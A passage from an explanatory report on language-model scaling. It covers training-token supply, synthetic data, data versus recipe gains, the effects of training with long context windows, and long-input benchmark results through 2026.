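| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

These counts are growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the count would have risen from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 86 trillion two years later. The largest count in the table is 40 trillion, from April 2025.

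Closed models are probably not close to the limit either. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 took, uses about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 180 trillion even at 2,000 tokens per parameter.

If the largest runs now use about 33 trillion tokens and growth returns to 2.4-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. If token counts only double every two years or so, as they did between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they will reach it around 2032. The later half of the original range therefore looks more likely. But the uncertainty in the size of the supply matters more, because it spans a factor of ten.

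Developers could keep scaling models after a training run had used all the available text. Epoch AI calculated that with a fixed 300 trillion tokens, they could keep making models bigger and gain as much as they would from about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. This calculation uses the original Chinchilla formula, so it has the same problems as that formula. Private messages and closed social media sites hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens, but training on them would violate people's privacy, and no single company has access to all of them.

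### Text written by models

Developers can also use models to produce training text, known as synthetic data, and some already do so on a large scale. According to the tracker, Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its training data included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Meta used no synthetic data in pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. The token counts of two models can therefore cover quite different mixtures of synthetic and other text.

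In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. They used two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model rephrased in clearer English or as questions and answers, and textbook chapters that it wrote from scratch.

Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at the larger data budgets. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but that advantage seemed to shrink for larger models.

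A developer who already filters web text carefully would probably gain less than this speed-up of 5 to 10 times. Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, and rewriting a messy page in clear English is partly a way of cleaning it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a stricter baseline, a model trained with well-tuned weight decay on 200 million tokens of real text, already repeated the best number of times. They had another model rephrase each document up to 32 times, which lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that the same reduction would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text. The gains had nearly levelled off by 32 rephrasings.

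At an average of 708 tokens each, those rephrasings come to about 3.7 billion tokens. They had the same effect as roughly 96 million extra tokens of real text, so each synthetic token had less than 3 percent of the effect of a real one. Another method cut documents into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next. It raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.80 times with fewer synthetic tokens, so the gain depends heavily on how developers make the synthetic text. The model doing the rewriting had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, and some of the benefit may come from that earlier training.

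It's hard to predict which methods will work. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes a rephrasing method used in a training set of 7 trillion tokens, reports that a better rephrasing model does not reliably produce better training text. Kang and colleagues similarly saw no consistent benefit from generators with more than about 8 billion parameters.

A common worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose the variety of human writing, and the loss compounds over generations. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rephrased text but did find the predicted pattern with synthetic textbooks. They tested only one generation, so they can't show what happens after several. Synthetic data has a better record where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, coding and games. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve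 geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

### Better text or better models?

Developers can also improve the text itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much this has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published training recipe (the model's design and training settings) and text collection. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

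The recipes ranged from GPT-2's, in 2019, to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection that its makers filtered with a program trained to recognise useful text. Patel and Han couldn't fairly compare losses because the models trained on different kinds of text, so they used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

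At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding one effect for the recipe and another for the text explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

The twelvefold gain in efficiency from text seems to come almost entirely from better quality rather than more tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText had enough text for that.

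Some of the 12.0 may reflect a closer match between the training text and the tests. A filter that favours clear, factual, educational pages will probably improve a model's performance on multiple-choice questions more than on other tasks.

The larger problem is that Patel and Han's runs were small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, took about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, a million times more than their largest runs. They suspect that text quality matters less for large models. A large model may be able to learn from almost any text, whereas a small one has little capacity to waste on poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which forces more repetition in a long training run. And many improvements to models were meant to make huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, rather than to save compute at small scale.

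Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide evidence that some improvements do grow with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Chinchilla's together accounted for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

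This supports Patel and Han's caution less than it first appears. The transformer, the largest improvement whose benefit grows with scale, came before 2019, and GPT-2 already used it. Gundlach and colleagues also found that four later changes to the transformer recipe, tested together, gave about the same benefit at every scale they tried, though their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters. However, the change in advice on model size falls within Patel and Han's period, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it gave a factor of 3.7 by 2023 but much less in small runs.

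*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to show how the choice of scale affects such estimates. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations using its 2026 methods, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new methods look about 3.3 times better. If the company instead tests the new methods at last year's 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the old ones need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. Both figures are correct for the scale at which they were measured.

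The ratio of the gain from text to the gain from recipes could easily be different at the scale of the best current models. If the gain from recipes were three times larger there and the gain from text half as large, recipes would be ahead by about 11 to 6. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle this, and it would be very expensive. But at the scale Patel and Han tested, the choice of text clearly mattered a great deal.

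### Forecasts stated in raw tokens

Suppose a forecaster expects a developer with 1 trillion tokens to train on ten times as many. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla formula to estimate how several ways of adding tokens would change the loss if the model's size stayed the same. The estimate for rephrasing is especially rough because it uses the gain of 1.48 times from an experiment with only 200 million tokens of real text.

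| Source of the extra tokens | Growth in distinct or repeated tokens | Equivalent fresh text | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text of the same quality | 10 times | 10 times | 0.048 |
| Ten epochs, by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | 10 times | 7.8 times | 0.045 |
| Ten epochs, if repeats are worth half as much as fresh text | 10 times | 5.5 times | 0.039 |
| 32 rephrasings of each document | about 20 times | 1.48 times | 0.011 |

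Moderate repetition loses surprisingly little of the benefit of new text. Even if repeated tokens are worth only half as much as new ones, ten epochs give about four fifths of the benefit of ten times as much new text. The loss curve is already so flat that losing almost half of the effective tokens makes little difference. Rephrasing adds the most tokens but lowers the loss the least.

Raw token counts can also make progress look too small. DeepSeek went from 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro, and the refitted formula predicts that the extra text alone would lower the loss by only about 0.008. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that even the smaller V4 model, which uses fewer parameters per token than V3.2, beats V3.2 on most benchmarks after pretraining alone. To predict this improvement, a forecaster with the correct token count would also have needed to know what text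 DeepSeek would use and how it planned to train on it.

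## What training on longer context windows does to a model

A developer can lengthen the training context window without adding any text. The same tokens go into the model in fewer, longer pieces, so on average the model predicts each token from more preceding text.

One reason to expect training on longer windows to help is that a model has more context when it predicts later tokens. It has 999 tokens to go on when it predicts the thousandth, but only one when it predicts the second. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on a token falls as a power law with its position in the context. If that curve continued past the end of the window, longer windows would keep lowering the average loss, by less each time. But Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained with windows of 1,024 tokens, and losses within one window can't show how a model trained on a longer one would perform.

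### Why more context can raise the loss

An ideal predictor never does worse with more context, because it can ignore anything that doesn't help. A real model has to learn what to ignore, and it has a limited amount of text to learn from. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, separate these two effects. With a window of l tokens and D training tokens, their loss is roughly

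$$L(l,D) = C_0 + \frac{C}{l^{\gamma}} + \frac{B(l)}{D^{\beta(l)}}$$

The first two terms add up to the loss of the best possible predictor that sees only the last l tokens. C₀ is the part of that loss that would remain even with unlimited context, and γ sets how quickly the benefit of more context shrinks. The last term is the gap in loss between that predictor and the trained model. It looks like the token term in the Chinchilla formula, except that B and β depend on the window.

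To check the first part, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 as a stand-in for the ideal predictor and gave it different amounts of context from OpenWebText. The formula fitted the losses well. It also fitted the losses on a collection of text that the model had probably never seen, because the text contained words that Meta's filters screen for, so memorised text doesn't explain the fit.

To explain why the last term rises with l, they treat each input as a point in a space. The model's error on a new input depends on how far away the nearest training example is. In two dimensions, halving that distance takes about four times as many examples, but in ten dimensions it takes about a thousand times as many. Longer inputs can differ from each other in more ways, which adds dimensions, so the same amount of training text leaves a larger error. This argument only gives an upper limit on the error, so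 it makes the rise plausible but doesn't prove it.

An artificial example shows both parts of the loss. The answer to each question depended on two bits in a sequence of 60, so a model could determine it only if both bits were visible. With 30 bits visible, the lowest possible loss was 0.243 and a small trained network reached 0.250. With all 60 visible, the lowest possible loss was zero and the network reached 0.051. The network's total loss fell substantially, but the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss grew from 0.007 to 0.051.

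In that example, more context was still worth having. Whether it is depends on which of the two changes is larger at each step. These numbers are invented:

| Change in window | Fall in the best possible loss | Rise in learning error, little text | Rise in learning error, more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 tokens | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
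| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.034 |

With little training text, the total loss is lowest with a context window of 4,000 tokens. With more text, the model learns to use long inputs better, so each doubling of the window adds less error, and the loss is lowest at 8,000 tokens. In general, the best window is the length at which the error added by lengthening it further cancels the benefit of more context, and this length increases with the amount of training text.

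Shi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with half the usual layers, or about 80 million parameters. They trained it with different context windows on 200 million to 750 million tokens from long web documents, stopping each run when the loss on held-out text began to rise. Each amount of text had a best window, and longer windows gave a higher loss even though the extra context was relevant. The best window grew with the amount of text, as they had predicted.

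DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 44,000 times more text than the largest run in this experiment. If the best window keeps growing with data, it could be far longer for such a model than any Shi and colleagues tried, so these lengths shouldn't be read as limits on current models.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when already-trained models answered questions. In one task from RULER, a set of artificial tests of long inputs, the input joins many paragraphs, only one of which contains the answer. As the researchers gave the model access to more of the text, accuracy first rose, because the answer was more likely to be included, and then fell. When they put most of the answers near the end of the text, accuracy peaked at a shorter length. The best length therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

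### How context and training text are connected

A forecaster needs γ for ordinary text to estimate how quickly the benefit of context runs out. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured a γ of 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

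The researchers estimated γ by training models on increasing amounts of text and recording the loss at each position. They couldn't measure it by counting which token follows each sequence, because almost every long sequence occurs only once. As the amount of text increased, the early part of the loss curve stabilized, and they fitted γ to that part. On TinyStories, three model designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is mostly a property of the text.

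Each doubling of the context leaves a fraction 2^−γ of the loss that more context could still remove. That is about 80 percent for TinyStories and 83 percent for WikiText. Suppose that with 16 tokens of context, unlimited further context could lower the loss by 1. This is how much would be left to gain at longer lengths:

| Tokens of context | TinyStories, γ = 0.325 | WikiText, γ = 0.265 |
|---|---|---|
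| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| 64 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| 128 | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| 1,024 | 0.259 | 0.332 |
| 131,072 | 0.053 | 0.092 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

Going from 16 to 32 tokens lowers the loss on TinyStories by 0.20, while going from 131,072 tokens to over a million lowers it by only 0.026. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the range Cagnetta and colleagues fitted, so they are only a rough guide to the curve's shape. The exponent can be very different for other data. Shi and colleagues fitted γ = 1.18 on another of their artificial datasets, where each doubling would leave only 44 percent of the loss that longer context can remove.

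These losses are averages over all tokens, which can hide how useful distant context is. In a detective novel, few words depend on a clue from 200 pages earlier, so seeing the clue barely changes the average loss. But the answer to who committed the murder may depend on it entirely.

Cagnetta and colleagues wanted γ mainly to explain β, the token exponent in the Chinchilla formula. They derive β from two properties of the text, γ and how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance, instead of fitting it to many training runs.

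For example, "sea" is more likely than usual to appear soon after "ship", slightly more likely a hundred tokens later, and barely more likely ten thousand tokens later. Suppose the strength of the strongest such connections falls as 1/l^δ, where l is the distance in tokens. With D tokens of training text, chance variation in the word counts is about 1/√D. A model can only learn connections that are stronger than this noise, so the greatest distance at which it can use context is where the two are equal:

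$$\frac{1}{l^{\delta}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad l \propto D^{1/(2\delta)}$$

The loss that more context could still remove is proportional to 1/l^γ. Putting in the usable distance gives the loss above the floor:

$$L - C_0 \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\delta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma}{2\delta}$$

With the TinyStories value of γ and an invented δ of 1, a hundred times more training text would let a model use context ten times further back. The loss above the floor would fall to about 47 percent of its earlier value.

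The measured exponents for GPT-2-style and Llama-style models trained on both collections closely matched the predictions. The match was better for larger windows, as the theory predicts, because a short window stops a model from using all the context it has enough data to learn from. The theory also correctly predicted how much more training text a model needs to use more distant context.

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use context within the usable distance well, so that most of the remaining loss comes from text further away. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for simpler models, such as shallow networks. They also studied training in which the amount of text, rather than model size or training time, limits performance. It's an open question how well the formula describes a training run on trillions of tokens from many sources.

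If the theory is even roughly right, a forecaster can't estimate the gains from ten times more text and a ten times longer window separately and then add them. More text lowers the loss largely by teaching the model to use more distant context. A longer window therefore helps only if there is enough text to learn from, and more text helps less if the window is too short.

### Training on long books

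In the experiments so far, researchers measured loss with the whole window available to the model. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) instead studies how well models do on short tests after training with long windows.

The researchers trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on Project Gutenberg's collection of mostly old books. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that long windows would contain connected text. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens, in four passes over 2.5 billion. For each model size, they varied only the context window, using seven lengths that doubled from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They trained at least three copies of each model from different random starting points and averaged the results.

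Scores on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, and on closed-book multiple-choice questions were highest with windows of about 2,048 tokens. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens. Beyond those lengths, performance got steadily worse at all four model sizes.

Their explanation is that a model doesn't need to memorise a fact if it can look it up in the context. Suppose chapter 1 of a novel mentions that a character is a doctor, and chapter 5 depends on it. With a window too short to include chapter 1, training can reduce the error in chapter 5 only by storing the fact in the weights, or at least a general pattern that makes it easier to guess. With a long window, the model can reduce the same error by learning to look back at chapter 1. It may then do worse on a test that provides no earlier text to look back at.

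Uzunoglu and colleagues support this with a short proof. A model with a longer window can always copy one with a shorter window by ignoring the extra text, so it needs to store no more information in its weights to reach the same error. This shows that models with longer windows could store less information, but it doesn't show whether they do.

A control experiment is more persuasive. It filled the long windows with shuffled 512-token pieces from different books, which kept the length but removed any useful distant context. The loss stayed almost the same for all windows, with neither the early improvement nor the later worsening. The harm therefore doesn't come from long inputs alone or from repeating the text four times, since the control had both.

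They tested the explanation more directly by training Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight short passages came before each question. For some models, all eight were on the subject of the exam. For others, all eight were on a different subject. Relevant passages during training had these effects on the finished models:

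| Model | Change in accuracy with no passages | Change in the gap between helpful and misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −5.4 points | +42.8 points |
| 1.7 billion | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| 4 billion | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| 8 billion | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| 14 billion | −6.3 | +18.0 |

The models trained with relevant passages depended more on whatever passages they were given, and scored lower without them. The 8-billion-parameter model's drop of 1.7 points could be chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. To check whether these models scored lower only because they were trained with passages and tested without them, Uzunoglu and colleagues put eight irrelevant passages before the test questions. The models trained with relevant passages still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than the others.

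Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained only part of each model. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, while researchers associate the feed-forward layers with stored facts. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 12 points lower with misleading passages when they trained only its attention layers than when they trained only its feed-forward layers.

This is good evidence that models can come to rely on context instead of their weights. However, the eight passages totaled only a few hundred tokens, so the experiment tests the effect of the context's relevance rather than its length. The effect also depends on the task. In other experiments, tiny models became more dependent on worked examples when they learned to manipulate strings of bits or letters, but not when they learned digit-by-digit arithmetic. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models rely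 on context when that is easier than learning the rule.

There are several reasons not to treat 2,048 or 8,192 tokens as a general limit. The best window seems to depend on the length of the test:

| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, text prediction | 28 | 512 |
| Closed-book multiple choice | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA, text prediction | 88 | 2,048 |
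| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN, text prediction | 504 | 8,192 |

In each case the best window is about 15 to 32 times the length of the test. If this held for tests of 10,000 tokens, the best window would be 150,000 to 320,000 tokens, though five tests are too few to establish such a rule. More importantly, none of these tests is long enough to benefit from a window of 32,768 tokens, so the experiment measured only what a model loses from training with long windows.

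The best window didn't clearly increase with model size. But the largest model was small by current standards, and all of the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether more text would increase the best window, as Shi and colleagues predict. The two explanations could lead to quite different forecasts. More data should help if long windows mainly do harm because they are hard to learn from, but more data of the same kind might not help if models store less because the answer is already in the window.

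### The cost of attention

Long windows also take more compute. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so an input twice as long involves about four times as many comparisons. With a fixed number of training tokens, though, doubling the window halves the number of inputs, so the total number of comparisons only roughly doubles.

Adding this work to the usual estimate of 6ND, using the operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues, gives

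$$C \approx 6ND\left(1 + \frac{l}{12w}\right)$$

where w is the model's width. If w is 10,000, the extra cost is about 7 percent for a window of 8,192 tokens and 109 percent for 131,072. For a window of just over a million tokens, the whole run would cost almost ten times as much as 6ND.

Uzunoglu and colleagues measured something similar. Training their largest model took 36 hours of processor time with a window of 512 tokens, 41 hours with 4,096 and 118 hours with 32,768. The formula predicts that the longest window would take 2.7 times as long as the shortest, but it took 3.3 times as long. In those 118 hours, a developer could have trained the model with the shortest window on more than three times as much text.

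Some designs avoid comparing every pair of tokens. Linear transformers and modern recurrent models, for example, keep a summary of earlier text whose size doesn't grow with the input. These designs need much less compute for long inputs, and the formula above doesn't apply to them.

### Short inputs first, long inputs later

Most developers of large models avoid the expense of using long windows throughout training. Shi and colleagues note that the usual practice is to pretrain on shorter inputs and then train further on longer ones, and they cite Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 had a window of about 8,000 tokens at the end of its second stage of pretraining and about 65,000 at the end of its third.

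Using a long window only at the end of training can save a great deal of compute. The table compares using a long window throughout training with using it for only the last 5 percent of tokens, a figure chosen for illustration. It uses the formula above with a width of 10,000 and shows compute relative to a run with an 8,192-token window throughout.

| Long window | Cost if used throughout | Cost if used for the last 5 percent |
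|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| 131,072 | 1.96 | 1.05 |
| 1,048,576 | 9.1 | 1.41 |

Training in stages may also do less harm to what the model stores in its weights, because most of the training still happens with short windows. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite several studies in which starting with a short window and lengthening it was a more efficient way to teach models to use long inputs than training with the longest window throughout.

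It doesn't seem to remove the harm completely. On tests of knowledge and reasoning with short questions, long-window versions of OLMo 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8 billion to 32 billion parameters) did significantly worse than the short-window versions in 20 of 23 comparisons. In one further case, which wasn't tested for significance, the long-window version did better.

This evidence comes closest to how developers train large models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the longer window. The long-window versions also had additional training, which could itself have changed their scores. For instance, a model can forget some of what it learned earlier when it trains on a different mixture of text. Also, when the tests contain many questions, even a small drop can be statistically significant.

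Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a better-controlled version at small scale. They took 259-million-parameter models trained with a 512-token window and trained them on 2.5 billion more tokens at each longer length. Performance still improved up to an intermediate length and then declined. But those 2.5 billion tokens were a fifth of all the training, which may be a much larger share than a commercial developer would use.

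Developers train in stages, so forecasters can't infer much about how a model was trained from the size of its context window. Two models with million-token windows could have trained on very different numbers of inputs that long. A forecaster who extends a curve from experiments that used one window throughout is modeling a kind of training that large developers mostly don't do. The forecaster also can't assume that a developer who makes the window ten times longer has made the same change to pretraining.

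It would also be hard to find enough suitable text for pretraining entirely on very long inputs. An average web page has about 1,750 tokens, by the figures Villalobos and colleagues used to estimate the supply of text, so a window of a million tokens would hold about 600 pages. Most of those pages would be unrelated, and models gained nothing from longer windows of unrelated text in the control experiment with shuffled pieces of books. Books and large collections of code are more useful, but they are a small part of the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI expects to be available.

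## How much models gain from longer inputs in use

Users can choose how much extra text a trained model reads before it answers, such as worked examples, a folder of contracts or a month of emails. Anyone who expects longer context windows to make models much more capable needs an estimate of how much this text improves the answers.

### Predicting scores from compute and prompt length

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for a model's score on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

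$$\text{score} = \left[1-e^{-A\,(C/C_c)^{\alpha}}\right]\times\left[1-e^{-B\,(n/n_c)^{\beta}}\right]\times S$$

C is training compute and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The other letters in the brackets are constants fitted to each task. A, B, α and β are unrelated to the Chinchilla constants of the same names. Each bracket starts at zero, rises, and levels off at 1. S is a penalty that stays close to 1 while the prompt fits in the window and drops to almost zero when it doesn't.

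Because the brackets multiply, a low value in one limits the score, however high the other is. If the compute bracket is 0.2, the score cannot exceed 20 percent, however long the prompt is.

They fitted the formula to 12 versions of Meta's Llama 2, with either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and, for each size, six context windows from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The test set had 65,500 items in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation into English. They lengthened prompts by putting more worked examples before the question, up to 511 of them. The average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. When they refitted the formula without prompts over 10,000 tokens, it predicted scores on those longer prompts with errors of 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006, respectively.

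The arithmetic constants (A = 9.96, C_c = 9.7 × 10²⁹ and α = 0.26) give the highest score that any prompt could produce at a given level of compute:

| Training compute | Ceiling on the arithmetic score |
|---|---|
| 7.8 × 10²² (Llama 2 7B) | 13 percent |
| 1.5 × 10²³ (Llama 2 13B) | 16 percent |
| 7.8 × 10²³ | 23 percent |
| 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 38 percent |

Ten times more compute raises the smaller model's ceiling from 13 to 23 percent, while a longer prompt can only bring the score closer to the ceiling. The table also makes the fit look less impressive, because an average error of one percentage point is fairly large when the scores can't exceed 16 percent.

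The bottom two rows are extrapolations, since compute varied by only a factor of two among the 12 models. Montgomery and colleagues checked the formula on five other models, whose compute spanned a factor of about 80. It predicted Llama 2 70B's arithmetic score to within 0.002. Models from other developers scored 2 to 7 points higher in arithmetic than predicted. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 5.7 points higher, a large error given that its predicted ceiling was only about 11 percent. The largest error was on common-sense questions, where Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points above the prediction. The formula leaves out the quality of the training text and everything developers do after pretraining, so it works best within one family of models.

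The constants A and C_c also can't be interpreted separately, because they affect the score only through the combination A/C_c^α, and many different pairs give exactly the same curve. The fitted C_c for arithmetic is just below 10³⁰, the largest value the researchers allowed their program to try, so it doesn't show how much compute a model needs to master arithmetic.

Worked examples are also an unusual kind of long input. The first few show the model what sort of answer to give, and the five-hundredth adds almost nothing, so the score levels off quickly. In a folder of contracts, by contrast, the one clause that matters could be on any page. The formula is therefore weak evidence about how much models gain from long inputs that are full of new information.

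### Advertised and effective length

In the formula, long prompts do no harm until they overflow the window. Montgomery and colleagues' own check of their models gives a different picture. They ran the models on RULER, the set of artificial long-input tests mentioned earlier, which covers finding facts, following chains of references and combining information from many places. These are the results for two versions of the 13-billion-parameter model:

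| Input length | Accuracy with a 32,000-token window | Accuracy with a 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 85 percent | 82 percent |
| 8,000 | 73 | 68 |
| 16,000 | 62 | 59 |
| 32,000 | 38 | 48 |
| 64,000 | 0 | 45 |
| 128,000 | 0 | 16 |

The advertised window is the longest input the software accepts. The effective context length is the input length up to which a model still does a given task at a given accuracy, so a figure for it cannot be interpreted without the task and the accuracy threshold. For the model with the longer window, the effective length is a little over 4,000 tokens at 80 percent accuracy and nearly 30,000 at 50 percent.

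The longer window did help at 32,000 tokens, where accuracy was 48 percent instead of 38. Models tend to do badly at the edge of their window, so a developer who wants good performance at a given length may have to train for a longer one.

### From finding a sentence to learning a subject

The oldest common test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Most recent models get nearly perfect scores, partly because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. NoLiMa, a harder version, removes the shared words. In one example, the tester hides a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum and asks which character has been to Helsinki. Answering also requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki.

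In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the input is a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for poems on the same subject. The model must reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the third, and the other answers act as decoys. The difficulty depends on the number of similar passages, usually two, four or eight. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between points labelled with codes. The answer isn't written anywhere in the text, so the model must trace the links to find which points can be reached from a given start.

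CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn something new from its input and then use it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for an invented drone, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

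The inputs in CL-bench average only about 10,000 tokens, so they fit within these models' context windows. The models most often failed by overlooking information in the context or misapplying it. But the scoring is very strict, because an answer must meet all of about 17 requirements to pass. A model with an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each one would pass only about 24 percent of tasks. The low scores could therefore come from models that learn most of the material but rarely all of it.

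### How accuracy falls as inputs grow

Long inputs often contain harder problems as well as more text. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber separated the two by keeping the question and the hidden sentence that answered it the same, and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around that sentence. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight lengths and with the sentence in eleven positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, even on questions that the better models answered easily in short inputs. It fell faster when the question and the sentence had less in common, and faster still when the text contained decoys, such as the best writing advice from a professor when the question asked for a classmate's.

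Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which sells software for finding relevant text so that a model doesn't have to read everything. Chroma therefore has a commercial interest in the result, but the researchers published their code, and other tests have had similar findings.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured the decline on tasks closer to office work. A program generated a set of facts and then documents based on them, so every answer was known and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions were about a single document, some required combining several, and others were about people or things that didn't exist. Roig tested 26 open-weight models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 25 of them did worse at the longer length. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points.

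Eleven of the models could also take 200,000 tokens. Their median loss from the 32,000-token score was 10.3 points at 128,000 tokens and 20.8 points at 200,000, so it doubled over a fairly small increase in length. The averages hide some strange cases:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94 percent | 88 percent | 83 percent |
| GLM 4.7 | 86 | 83 | 57 |
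| GLM 4.6 | 93 | 86 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68 | 50 | 46 |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 lost fewer points than every other model except a very weak one that improved slightly. It then lost another 26 points by 200,000 tokens, a drop that a forecaster couldn't have predicted from the results at the two shorter lengths. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7 percent of the questions about nonexistent things at the shortest length and to 72 percent at the longest.

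Some of the loss occurs because the questions get harder, since more documents give the model more to count and compare. Roig tested no leading closed models and ran the tests before the large improvements of 2026.

### Long inputs in the leading models of 2026

Scores on the eight-passage version of MRCR are the clearest record of those improvements. The table combines results from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, the news site AIgazine, and OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The first two are secondary sources, and the input lengths don't match exactly.

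| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Within about a year, the best models went from failing this test at a million tokens to nearly saturating it. The declines that researchers measured in 2025 were therefore not a fixed property of language models or an unavoidable result of how attention works.

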